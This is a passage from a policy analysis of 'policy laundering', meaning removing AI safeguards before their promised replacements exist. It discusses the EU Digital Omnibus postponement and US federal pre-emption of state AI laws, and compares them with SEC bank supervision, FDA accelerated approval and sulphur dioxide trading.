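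This is a problem for any policy that relies only on a developer's safeguards, because those safeguards may be gone by the time the product reaches a user. But supervising everyone who modifies a model would be very difficult. In 2023, the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI models grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000. The website Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of which seem to be modified versions of others. Some of the people who made these versions know too little about the original model to find a new danger in it.

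According to Williams and colleagues, governments could regulate these downstream developers directly, require the original developer to limit what others can do to its model, or rely on guidance and clearer liability law. They expect rules on the original developers to be necessary, and recommend voluntary guidance for everyone. They would add direct rules for downstream developers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

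This seems about right for models that stay on a developer's servers, where it can refuse a dangerous fine-tuning request or test the result. It is harder to apply to downloaded models, because the original developer can no longer stop modifications. The options are then to make safeguards that are hard to remove, find whoever removes them, or not publish the weights. Williams and colleagues also warn that developers may become too restrictive if they have to answer for everything their customers do.

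There were surprisingly few verified cases of real harm from modified models when they wrote. They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. If so, the same difficulty is a reason to doubt that lawsuits will give downstream developers much incentive to be careful.

### Reputation, customers and insurance

Supporters of later controls often argue that companies already have good commercial reasons to enforce them, because a company with a dangerous product will lose its reputation and customers and pay more for insurance.

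This argument has some merit. Even without a regulator, the travel agency in Tsoy's example has a business reason to avoid giving bad advice. The person who receives the advice is its customer and will probably complain, and the agency can switch to another AI provider. Commercial pressure should work well for mistakes like these, when the buyer suffers from them and can tell whose fault they were.

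The threat of losing customers is a much weaker incentive for safety when the product harms somebody else. A gang that rents a telephone agent to defraud pensioners has no reason to leave the provider, and the pensioners were never its customers. Some buyers even want weaker safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it sought fewer refusals from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two restrictions may have improved its reputation with the public, but the company lost its largest government customer's business as a result.

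The evidence that reputation motivates enforcement is mixed. X eventually restricted Grok's image feature after the scandal over sexualised pictures, but regulators were already involved, so public anger may not have been the only cause. OpenAI acts against thousands of accounts a week for trying to copy its models but reports far fewer influence operations. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but the difference may show how much incentives matter, since a company has an obvious reason to spend more on protecting itself.

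Insurance could help with enforcement because insurers have their own money at stake. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal argument about responsibility for AI systems, predicts that insurers will tie premiums to particular safety practices once companies standardise how they document their systems. Cyber insurance developed this way, from broad, expensive policies to specialised ones that require certain security controls. But this is a forecast, and there is no evidence yet of how AI insurers or their customers behave. Insurers also need to know how often accidents happen and how much they cost, which is difficult for a new technology and nearly impossible for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

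An insurer also cares only about losses it would have to pay for. In the telephone example, a policy covering the full $1 million would cost the insurer $200,000 on average, because victims have a 20% chance of suing successfully. The insurer would offer a large discount for checks that cost $100,000. But the company can't pay out more than it owns, so without insurance it expects to lose only $60,000. Skipping both the checks and the policy would therefore be cheaper.

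A legislature could solve this by requiring such companies to carry insurance, as many countries do for drivers. The company would then have a reason to check its customers. But if the requirement is meant to replace an earlier safeguard, it has to be in force before the legislature removes that safeguard, and insurers have to be willing to sell the policies.

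## Whether the later rule arrives in time: delayed and pre-empted AI laws

A new law, like a compulsory insurance scheme, has to be in force before it can replace another safeguard. Lawmakers can easily get the order wrong, because they can postpone or repeal a duty with one vote, while its replacement may need technical standards, trained inspectors and a vote of its own. In 2026 the European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems to dates set in law. The US government, meanwhile, tried to remove state AI laws in favour of a national standard that Congress had not passed.

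### What the EU postponed

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but most of its duties start later. The heaviest duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and helping border officials. The second is AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later.

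In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for both listed uses and products in its Digital Omnibus package. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, and those for products on 2 August 2028, 12 months later.

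Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards on how to comply weren't ready and many member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. In their view, starting on time would therefore have cost companies too much. They also wrote that they wanted to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights".

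The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once standards or other support tools were available, according to a summary on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments share documents. This would have made the start date depend on committees in which the regulated companies take part. The EU's data protection authorities asked whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, and lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension, although lawmakers have shown that they will move a fixed date if enough people are unprepared.

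The Omnibus also changed some of the duties themselves. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support that understanding. AI in machinery moves from the Act's main high-risk regime to machinery law, where the Commission must write matching health and safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission may lift a duty in the AI Act only if product law gives at least equivalent protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

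This last rule is close to the equivalence test in the definition of policy laundering, and statutes rarely contain such a test. The machinery change is less careful, because lawmakers agreed to it before anybody had written the new requirements. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, a statement from a network of digital rights groups, adds that machinery law mainly protects people from physical injury. It may not help a warehouse worker whose pace and breaks depend on a machine's software.

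### What protects people until December 2027

Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants in spring 2027, and the system marks down anyone who took time off to raise children. Under the original timetable, the company that built the system would already have had to check for this kind of bias. The employer would have had to tell applicants that it was using the system and assign a competent person to oversee it. Now a rejected applicant has to rely on discrimination and data protection law. Those laws apply in full but help her only if she suspects that software was involved and can find evidence of what it did.

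Other parts of the AI Act do apply. The bans on manipulative techniques, social scoring and reading employees' emotions have been in force since February 2025, according to Legal 500. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement by giving the EU's AI Office detailed powers to inspect premises, demand access to certain systems and impose daily penalties on companies that don't cooperate.

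None of this would reveal the fault in the ranking system, since ranking applicants isn't a banned practice and a notice about AI doesn't make the ranking fair. The bodies that enforce equality law may also wait longer for evidence, because they must now request a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority. They can still ask the company directly where other laws give them that power. EDRi (2026) had warned in an open letter that the changes under discussion would seriously weaken these bodies.

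For some systems the delay may be permanent. The AI Act has always exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. When lawmakers moved the start date for listed uses, they gave companies 16 more months to qualify for this exemption. It covers a whole type and model, so one unit on the market in time is enough. A company could sell its ranking system to one employer in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to others for years without meeting the high-risk duties. A competitor that launched an identical system in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, but it has no end date for private employers' systems.

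The exemption also gives a company a reason not to fix a flawed design, because the fix might count as a significant change and end the exemption. Software changes often, so many systems may lose their exemption fairly soon, depending on what regulators treat as significant.

The postponement therefore only partly fits the definition of policy laundering. Lawmakers can fairly call it a delay for systems launched in 2028, since the promised control is the original rule with a later date. But for systems launched during the extra 16 months, they have replaced the safeguard with a rule that may never apply, while assuring the public that protection has not fallen.

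### Whether the delay was necessary

The best defence of the delay is that a law without standards or inspectors produces paperwork instead of safety. A bank that must make its credit-scoring system "accurate" needs to know how accurate, for which customers and by what test. Without a standard, it might pay consultants to write a long file that its regulator has no way to judge, and a regulator in another country might want something different. Large banks could afford this, but small companies might not be able to. Everyone would then have to redo the work when the standard was published.

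People with very different interests accept part of the case for delay. TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, an opinion piece by an executive at an AI hardware company, argues that standards, authorities and conformity checks were not ready. Romania's data protection authority, ANSPDCP, reports that the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, called some of the reasons for delay at least partly objective. But the two bodies also asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timetable because AI was changing so quickly (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

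Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but also wanted the EU to raise the computing threshold at which a model counts as a systemic risk. The consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation, almost entirely for the benefit of big technology companies. ECNL, a non-profit law centre, criticised the Commission in *AI Omnibus* for proposing such large changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, also criticised the delay, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had only bought itself time and left the law's real problems in place.

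EDRi mainly objects that the Commission should have finished the standards and guidance instead of reopening the law. The Commission and the member states were responsible for much of the preparation, and then cited the lack of it as a reason for delay. The reason is still valid, since a company can't follow a standard that doesn't exist. But the delay also rewards governments that fail to appoint a regulator.

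The defence is convincing for duties that depend on a missing standard, such as those on accuracy and resistance to attack, but much weaker for duties that don't. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell its workers that it is about to use a high-risk system, or to put somebody in charge of it, yet lawmakers postponed these duties too.

Lawmakers also showed that they could act without standards when they wanted to. After the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, they used the same Omnibus to ban AI systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the law came into force. It covers systems built for this purpose and those whose providers could foresee such images but lack reasonable measures to prevent them. Providers have to compare their measures with the state of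 the art. This requirement is vague and will lead to disputes, but lawmakers thought the harm was serious enough to accept that. People who lose a job or a loan because of a biased system could reasonably ask lawmakers to treat that harm the same way.

### Whether the EU will be ready this time

A delay is easier to defend if people use it to finish the missing work. In October 2025 the European standards bodies made an exception and let some AI standards skip their final formal vote. If the earlier consultation goes well, they publish the standard and leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One result is a standard on quality management, which was adopted in July 2026 and applies from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Germany has also chosen its main AI regulator,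 the Federal Network Agency.

Other preparations for the Act's high-risk rules are less advanced. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, but Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) was still citing a draft on 12 November. A lawyer quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) said in October that member states were still setting up their authorities. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reported that the public register of high-risk systems would not open until the second half of 2027.

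The Commission also has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start, to explain how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them. If it misses that date, companies will have the same argument for a delay that they had in 2026.

### Removing US rules before a replacement exists

The United States has no general AI statute, so presidents have made much of federal AI policy through executive orders, which any successor can revoke. Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to send reports to the government, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo anything that obstructed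 American leadership in AI. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published one that July.

Trump argued that the old rules held the industry back and didn't say that a later control would replace them, so this was not policy laundering. The action plan arrived roughly on time, but it was a plan for leadership and did not restore the duty to report.

States were passing their own laws in the meantime. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Some Republicans in Congress wanted a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

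Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. He said he wanted a single national standard and argued that, until one existed, the administration had to act against the worst state laws. This approach would remove state protections before a national standard replaced them, with no date set for that standard.

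Even the steps with deadlines were late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that agencies had not completed, or at least not announced, three steps due on 11 March. One was guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, on how its law applies to AI models. The FTC voted on 1 July, 112 days after the deadline, to ask for comments on a draft, which was still only a proposal at the end of November.

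An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) indicates that neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had yet produced a court ruling. But federal pressure can affect state law without a ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

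In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without opposition, but the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill then died in the Senate, and no federal duty replaced the ones it would have imposed.

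### Relying on the FTC

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework that relied largely on existing enforcement. Much of that enforcement would fall to the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

Section 5 has advantages. It already exists, covers nearly every industry, and doesn't need updating when the technology changes. If a company claims that its chatbot is safe for children and knows that it isn't, the FTC can act without an AI law.

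The FTC normally acts after a product is on sale, and it usually can't fine a company for a first breach. It would also struggle to act against a developer that makes no promises, because deception requires a misleading claim or omission. It could still argue that the developer's conduct was unfair, but it would have to prove that the conduct caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. State laws such as SB 53 help because they require some developers to publish safety frameworks, which the FTC can compare with what the developers do. If Congress overrode those laws and relied on Section 5 instead, it would remove some of the evidence the FTC needs.

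The FTC's draft also proposes that a federal regulatory scheme pre-empts a law like Colorado's original one wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Whoever is right, the FTC isn't an obvious replacement for state protections, because it uses its AI guidance partly to argue against them.

### Voluntary federal measures

The administration came closer to binding rules in spring 2026, when new models proved very good at finding security flaws. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the administration was briefly interested in licensing the most powerful models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, was much milder. Developers can voluntarily give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, so that they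 can find and fix weaknesses first. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days. A TechTarget article questions how voluntary this will be for companies that want government contracts.

Trump gave agencies 30 days for most of the order's tasks and 60 days for a framework on the most capable models, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The 60-day deadline was 1 August, and Park (2026), in *White House AI Framework Deadline Lapses Without Public Deliverables*, found no official notice or publication by that day. The article is weak evidence because it comes from a small news site and may be partly machine-written. Agencies may also have finished some of the work in secret or published it later. The deadline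 was only the president's instruction to his own staff, although Park calls it statutory, so nobody outside the government could enforce it.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. This is more useful than a general statement of principles because an independent auditor could find problems that a company would rather not look for. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

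Neither measure removed an existing safeguard, so neither is policy laundering. But a company could cite the accord, as it could a safety framework, to persuade a state legislature not to require audits.

### Promised dates and results

The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Safeguard removed or postponed | Control promised | Date promised | State today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
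| Digital Omnibus, listed uses | High-risk duties due August 2026 | The same duties, with standards | 2 December 2027 | Enacted; standards and guidance incomplete |
| Digital Omnibus, products | High-risk duties due August 2027 | The same duties, or equivalent product rules | 2 August 2028 | Enacted; machinery rules still to come |
| Executive Order 14179 | Developers' reports to the government | None, only an action plan | 180 days for the plan | Plan published; no new reporting duty |
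| Executive Order 14365 | State AI laws, through lawsuits and funding | A national standard and FTC guidance | None for the standard; 11 March 2026 for the guidance | No statute; guidance only proposed |
| March 2026 framework | State AI laws, if Congress agrees | A national standard and existing enforcement | None | No statute |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Voluntary early access and a framework for the most capable models | 1 August 2026 for the framework | Nothing public on the due date |
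| White House accord | None | Internal controls and outside audits | None reported | Signed; voluntary |

The EU has not yet kept any of its new promises on high-risk systems, because none is due. But it has the advantage of a fixed date. Anybody will be able to check on 3 December 2027 whether the duties apply, and lawmakers would have to pass another law in public to postpone them again. The American national standard has no deadline, so nobody can show that it is late, and its supporters can keep saying that it is coming while they oppose state laws.

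Companies have a legitimate complaint about conflicting state laws. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gives the example that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the information they could use to do it. A national law would solve this, which is a reason to pass one but not a reason to remove state protections while Congress is still deciding.

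Congress could avoid the gap by replacing state rules in the same act that removes them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all of which the bill itself covers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years. A time limit is better than a permanent ban because states would get their powers back if the federal rules disappointed them. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the changes in models between 2023 and 2026 support his objection.

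In November Trahan proposed a better solution, in which the federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. This would remove most of the risk of relying on a later rule, because a state would keep its protection until the federal one was at least as strong. Companies would still face differences between states, and somebody would have to decide which laws are "more protective" when one requires audits and another requires faster incident reports. The bill's prospects have improved since Democrats won majorities in both chambers, starting in January, in the midterm elections. But according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan has not yet published the full text.

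## Precedents in regulation: bank supervision, drug approval and emissions trading

It is too early to know whether the EU's postponed duties or an American national standard will do what their supporters promise. But US regulators have made similar exchanges in other fields, and some are old enough to judge. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks measure risk with their own models in return for closer supervision, and the supervision failed. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs before proving that they help patients, and the proof has often come late. A 1990 law let power plants choose how to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions as long as they measured all of them, and this requirement worked well.

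### The SEC and the investment banks

Broker-dealers buy and sell securities for customers and themselves. The SEC's net capital rule requires them to hold enough liquid assets to pay customers and creditors if they have to close. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained the calculation in a 2009 report. A firm starts with its net worth and subtracts anything it couldn't quickly turn into cash. It then marks down its securities by percentages called haircuts, which are larger for riskier holdings. If the haircut on a bond is 10%, a firm with $100 million of that bond can count only $90 million.

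The SEC normally sets the haircuts. In 2004 it offered large firms an exemption that let them calculate their own with internal risk models. In return, the parent company had to let the SEC supervise the whole group, including previously unregulated affiliates. The parent also had to report its capital under the international Basel standards for banks, notify the SEC if its capital ratio was likely to fall below 10%, and keep enough cash and liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured loans. Five investment banks without another main regulator joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

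Both sides had sensible reasons for the exchange. The banks wanted lower capital charges, and the European Union was going to restrict their European business unless a regulator supervised the whole group. The SEC wanted to see problems in a parent company before they reached the broker-dealer. It expected the models to reduce the haircuts, so it also set a minimum dollar amount of capital.

#### What the supervisors did

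In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns, and by that Sunday it had agreed to be sold to JP Morgan with support from the Federal Reserve. A senator asked the SEC's Office of Inspector General to investigate the agency's supervision of the bank. The resulting audit, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), reports that only about 13 people monitored the five banks under SEC supervision and another seven were responsible for inspecting them. The inspection office had no head. The SEC's chairman had decided in March 2007 to move inspections to that office, but 18 months later its staff had three in progress and had completed none.

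The SEC had also approved four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before finishing its inspections of their risk controls. The rule assigned work on those controls to outside auditors, but SEC staff then let the banks' internal auditors do some of it. US aviation regulators similarly relied on Boeing's own employees to check its aircraft.

The monitors knew that Bear Stearns was borrowing heavily and that its mortgage securities sometimes exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short-staffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages, and worked so close to the traders that their independence was doubtful. But they didn't make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or its debt. The finance professor who advised the Inspector General found no sign that they had pressed it to raise capital before March 2008. They behaved as if they had no mandate to do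 so while its capital ratio stayed above 10%.

Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout, even in its last week. It had to hold $5 billion in liquid assets and had about $21 billion in early March 2008. The liquidity test assumed that a bank in trouble might lose its unsecured loans but could still borrow against good collateral, and that month lenders refused to provide even those secured loans. Bear Stearns had worried about this since 2006 and had tried to arrange guaranteed credit. It had also developed a 60-day test that was more realistic than the one its regulator required, because it didn't assume secured loans would always be available.

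In a clear case of decoupling, the programme's stated mission included protecting the wider financial system, but none of the SEC's criteria for judging its success directly concerned a bank's failure and its effect on that system. According to the Inspector General, the programme may well have met those criteria.

In the audit, the Inspector General did not claim that poor supervision caused the collapse. GAO reports that the SEC division in charge called the audit "fundamentally flawed", though it accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. SEC staff also told GAO that their reviews had led four of the banks to modify their capital calculations. The SEC wasn't alone in trusting banks' models. GAO notes that several large commercial banks lost billions of dollars on highly rated mortgage-based securities, far more than their models had implied.

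Still, the voluntary design made strict supervision difficult. A bank could leave the programme at any time, so a supervisor who demanded too much might lose the right to supervise it. SEC staff admitted that this created tension whenever they wanted tougher requirements. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008. By then Lehman had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the other two banks were moving to supervision by the Federal Reserve. Cox said in his *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work".

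#### The myth of the 12-to-1 limit

Many accounts of the financial crisis say that the SEC abolished a limit on borrowing in 2004. The economist Andrew Lo (2012) traced this claim to an August 2008 article by Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, who wrote that the old rule had limited a broker-dealer's debt to about 12 times its net capital. Two months later, The New York Times reported that leverage at Bear Stearns had reached 33 to 1 after the SEC loosened its rules. The two numbers seemed to explain the crisis, and several prominent economists and legal scholars repeated the story.

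The old rule's limit of 15 to 1, with a warning level of 12 to 1, covered only unsecured debt. The large broker-dealers were using a different test, which required net capital of at least 2% of what their customers owed them. Lo explains that the SEC did not change these restrictions in 2004. GAO found that the five banks had no explicit limit on total leverage before or after joining the programme.

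GAO's figures also show that high leverage existed before the exemption. They measure each parent company's assets per dollar of its own capital.

| Parent company | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

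Three of the four had higher leverage in 1998 than in 2006. Bear Stearns isn't in the table, but its ratio was also above 28 in 1998.

However, all four had higher leverage in 2007 than in 2003, and the exemption might have contributed to this. A bank that used its models to shrink its haircuts could hold more securities with the same capital. SEC staff told GAO that the banks generally hadn't done this, and officials at one bank attributed its rising leverage to market conditions. Both had reasons to play down the exemption's effect. The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012), a reply to Lo on an economics blog, accepts that the permitted ratio stayed the same but argues that the rule change still mattered.

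A regulator can weaken a limit without changing the number by changing how firms calculate what counts towards it. Anthropic gained a similar freedom when it redefined how its safety framework measures AI progress.

The SEC's exchange fits the definition of policy laundering. The SEC replaced haircuts it had set itself with ones the banks calculated, and it offered group supervision as the safeguard. It approved four of the banks before it had finished checking that their controls worked. Nobody had supervised the parent companies before, so on paper there was more oversight than in 2003, which counts against this reading. But a bank could start using its own models as soon as the SEC approved it, while much of the promised oversight was never carried out.

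### Drugs approved before the proof

A company normally has to show that a new drug benefits patients before selling it in the United States. In 1992, partly in response to HIV, the FDA created a faster route called accelerated approval (Domike, Raju and colleagues, 2024, *Expediting treatments in the 21st century*). It lets a company rely on a surrogate measure, a result reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug might be approved because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale.

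Getting a drug before its benefit is confirmed can be well worth the risk for someone with a fatal disease and no good treatment. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* gives a rough idea of the time saved. It covers 52 uses of drugs that had both accelerated approval and the FDA's "breakthrough" label, which marks unusually promising treatments. By January 2024, companies had satisfied the requirement for a confirmatory study in 26 cases, after a median of 27.6 months. If the FDA had waited for those studies, many patients would have received effective drugs more than two years later. The real saving is probably somewhat smaller, since companies would have worked faster if they couldn't sell the drugs until the studies were done.

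#### Late trials

In its 2022 report *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General examined all 278 accelerated approvals granted by the FDA's main drug centre from 1992 to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

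The 35 late cases were about a third of the approvals with unfinished trials and about one in eight of all accelerated approvals, so the common summary that "a third of the trials are late" is misleading. The lower figure, however, understates how often trials run late, because it leaves out those that finished late. Four of the 35 were between five and almost twelve years overdue. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with these overdue trials.

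Some delays aren't the company's fault, since patients may not want to join a trial in which they could receive a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. But a company also has a reason to delay, because it keeps earning money while its trial is unfinished and risks losing the approval if the trial fails. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won regular approval. Drugs with large benefits in their confirmatory trials tended to win it faster, while those with low benefit or safety concerns at the time of accelerated approval tended to take longer. This pattern is consistent with the incentive to delay, but it doesn't prove that companies stall, because weak drugs may also need longer trials to show any effect. In either case, a long delay is a warning sign for patients.

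#### Makena

The FDA approved Makena, an injection to reduce the risk of premature birth, on 3 February 2011, based on a small study of women who had already given birth early. Healio's *FDA requires withdrawal of preterm birth prevention drug approval* (2023) reports that the required follow-up study failed to show a benefit. Meanwhile, women were taking a drug that could cause blood clots and depression, and the FDA had approved eight generic versions that relied on the original approval.

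The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020. The manufacturer, Covis, contested this, and the agency held a public hearing in October 2022. Its advisers recommended withdrawal. According to the FDA official who presided over the hearing, Covis and the drug centre could then file further arguments until 6 March 2023. The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena and the generics on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023). Makena had been on the market for just over twelve years, including about two and a half years after the drug centre proposed withdrawing it.

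Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before had to force a drug approved on early data off the market, because other manufacturers had withdrawn theirs once the agency made its intentions clear. This suggests that the FDA can usually get such drugs withdrawn without a fight, but a company that does fight can keep selling for years.

Regulators also find it hard to remove the only treatment for a serious condition. Craven (2023), *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, reports that the FDA's commissioner called it tragic that researchers had not found an effective way to prevent premature birth, which disproportionately affects Black women. Withdrawing an unproven drug takes away something patients believe is helping them, so they are likely to feel it more than a refusal to approve a drug they had hoped to try.

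#### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the procedure in December 2022. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the law gives the FDA more power to ensure that a confirmatory trial is under way before approval. Companies must also report progress every six months. Starting the trial before approval addresses the timing problem, because a company that has already recruited patients and paid for a trial is much more likely to finish it than one that has only promised to start.

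There is still little evidence on whether delays have fallen. In January 2025 the HHS Office of Inspector General published a follow-up, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, but its main finding was about the approvals themselves, which raised concerns for 3 of the 24 drugs it reviewed. The figures on breakthrough drugs are slightly more helpful. In January 2024, five of the 52 required studies were behind schedule and seven had not started. The median time since approval for those seven was 13.3 months, so about half of those approvals probably came before the law, and the spread of dates shows that at least one came after it. The law allows the FDA to insist on an early start but doesn't require it to do so every time.

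A proper test needs more time. If confirmation takes a little over two years, most drugs approved in 2023 would have been due for confirmation in 2025 or 2026. Researchers would then have to compare enough of them with earlier drugs to rule out chance.

Accelerated approval is mostly an open tradeoff rather than policy laundering. The FDA acknowledges that a surrogate measure is weaker evidence than proof of benefit, and the people who take the risk are usually the ones who hope to benefit. The tradeoff becomes hard to defend when a company's confirmatory trial is years late, because patients accepted the uncertainty on the understanding that it would be temporary.

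### Sulphur dioxide from power plants

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages people's lungs. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress set out to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. It created a fixed number of allowances each year, gave most of them to existing power plants, and required each plant to hold one allowance for every ton it emitted. Owners could buy and sell allowances, and they could choose whether to reduce emissions by switching to low-sulphur coal, installing scrubbers to clean the exhaust, or running a dirty plant less often.

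A government that gives up control over methods has to be able to trust the results. The law therefore required continuous monitors in the chimneys. The first group of plants had to install them by November 1993, more than a year before their limits took effect in January 1995. The monitors recorded emissions every hour, and the plants sent the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every three months. If a monitor broke down, the EPA's rules replaced the missing data with deliberately high estimates that became harsher the longer the gap lasted, which gave plant owners a good reason to fix it quickly.

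Penalties under the Acid Rain Program were nearly automatic. For each ton of emissions not covered by an allowance, a plant owed $2,000, adjusted for inflation, and lost one future allowance. The EPA didn't have to prove that the excess had hurt anybody or persuade a court to set a fine. Allowances usually cost less than $200 in the 1990s, so cheating made little financial sense. Owners who cut emissions further than necessary could sell their spare allowances or save them.

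In 1995 all 445 participating generating units held enough allowances to cover their emissions. They emitted about 5.3 million of the 8.7 million tons that their allowances permitted, partly because owners were saving allowances for the tighter limits due in 2000. Compliance stayed close to 100% in later years. The power plants that the programme eventually covered had emitted about 15.7 million tons in 1990. By 2007 their emissions were below the final cap of 8.95 million tons, three years early, and in 2010 they emitted about 5 million.

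The programme did not cause all of this. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states much cheaper to transport, so some plants would have switched to it anyway. In later years, cheap natural gas and stricter rules also helped to reduce emissions, and those rules made the original allowances almost worthless by 2012. But the monitors stayed in place throughout, and emissions kept falling even after the allowance market had largely collapsed.

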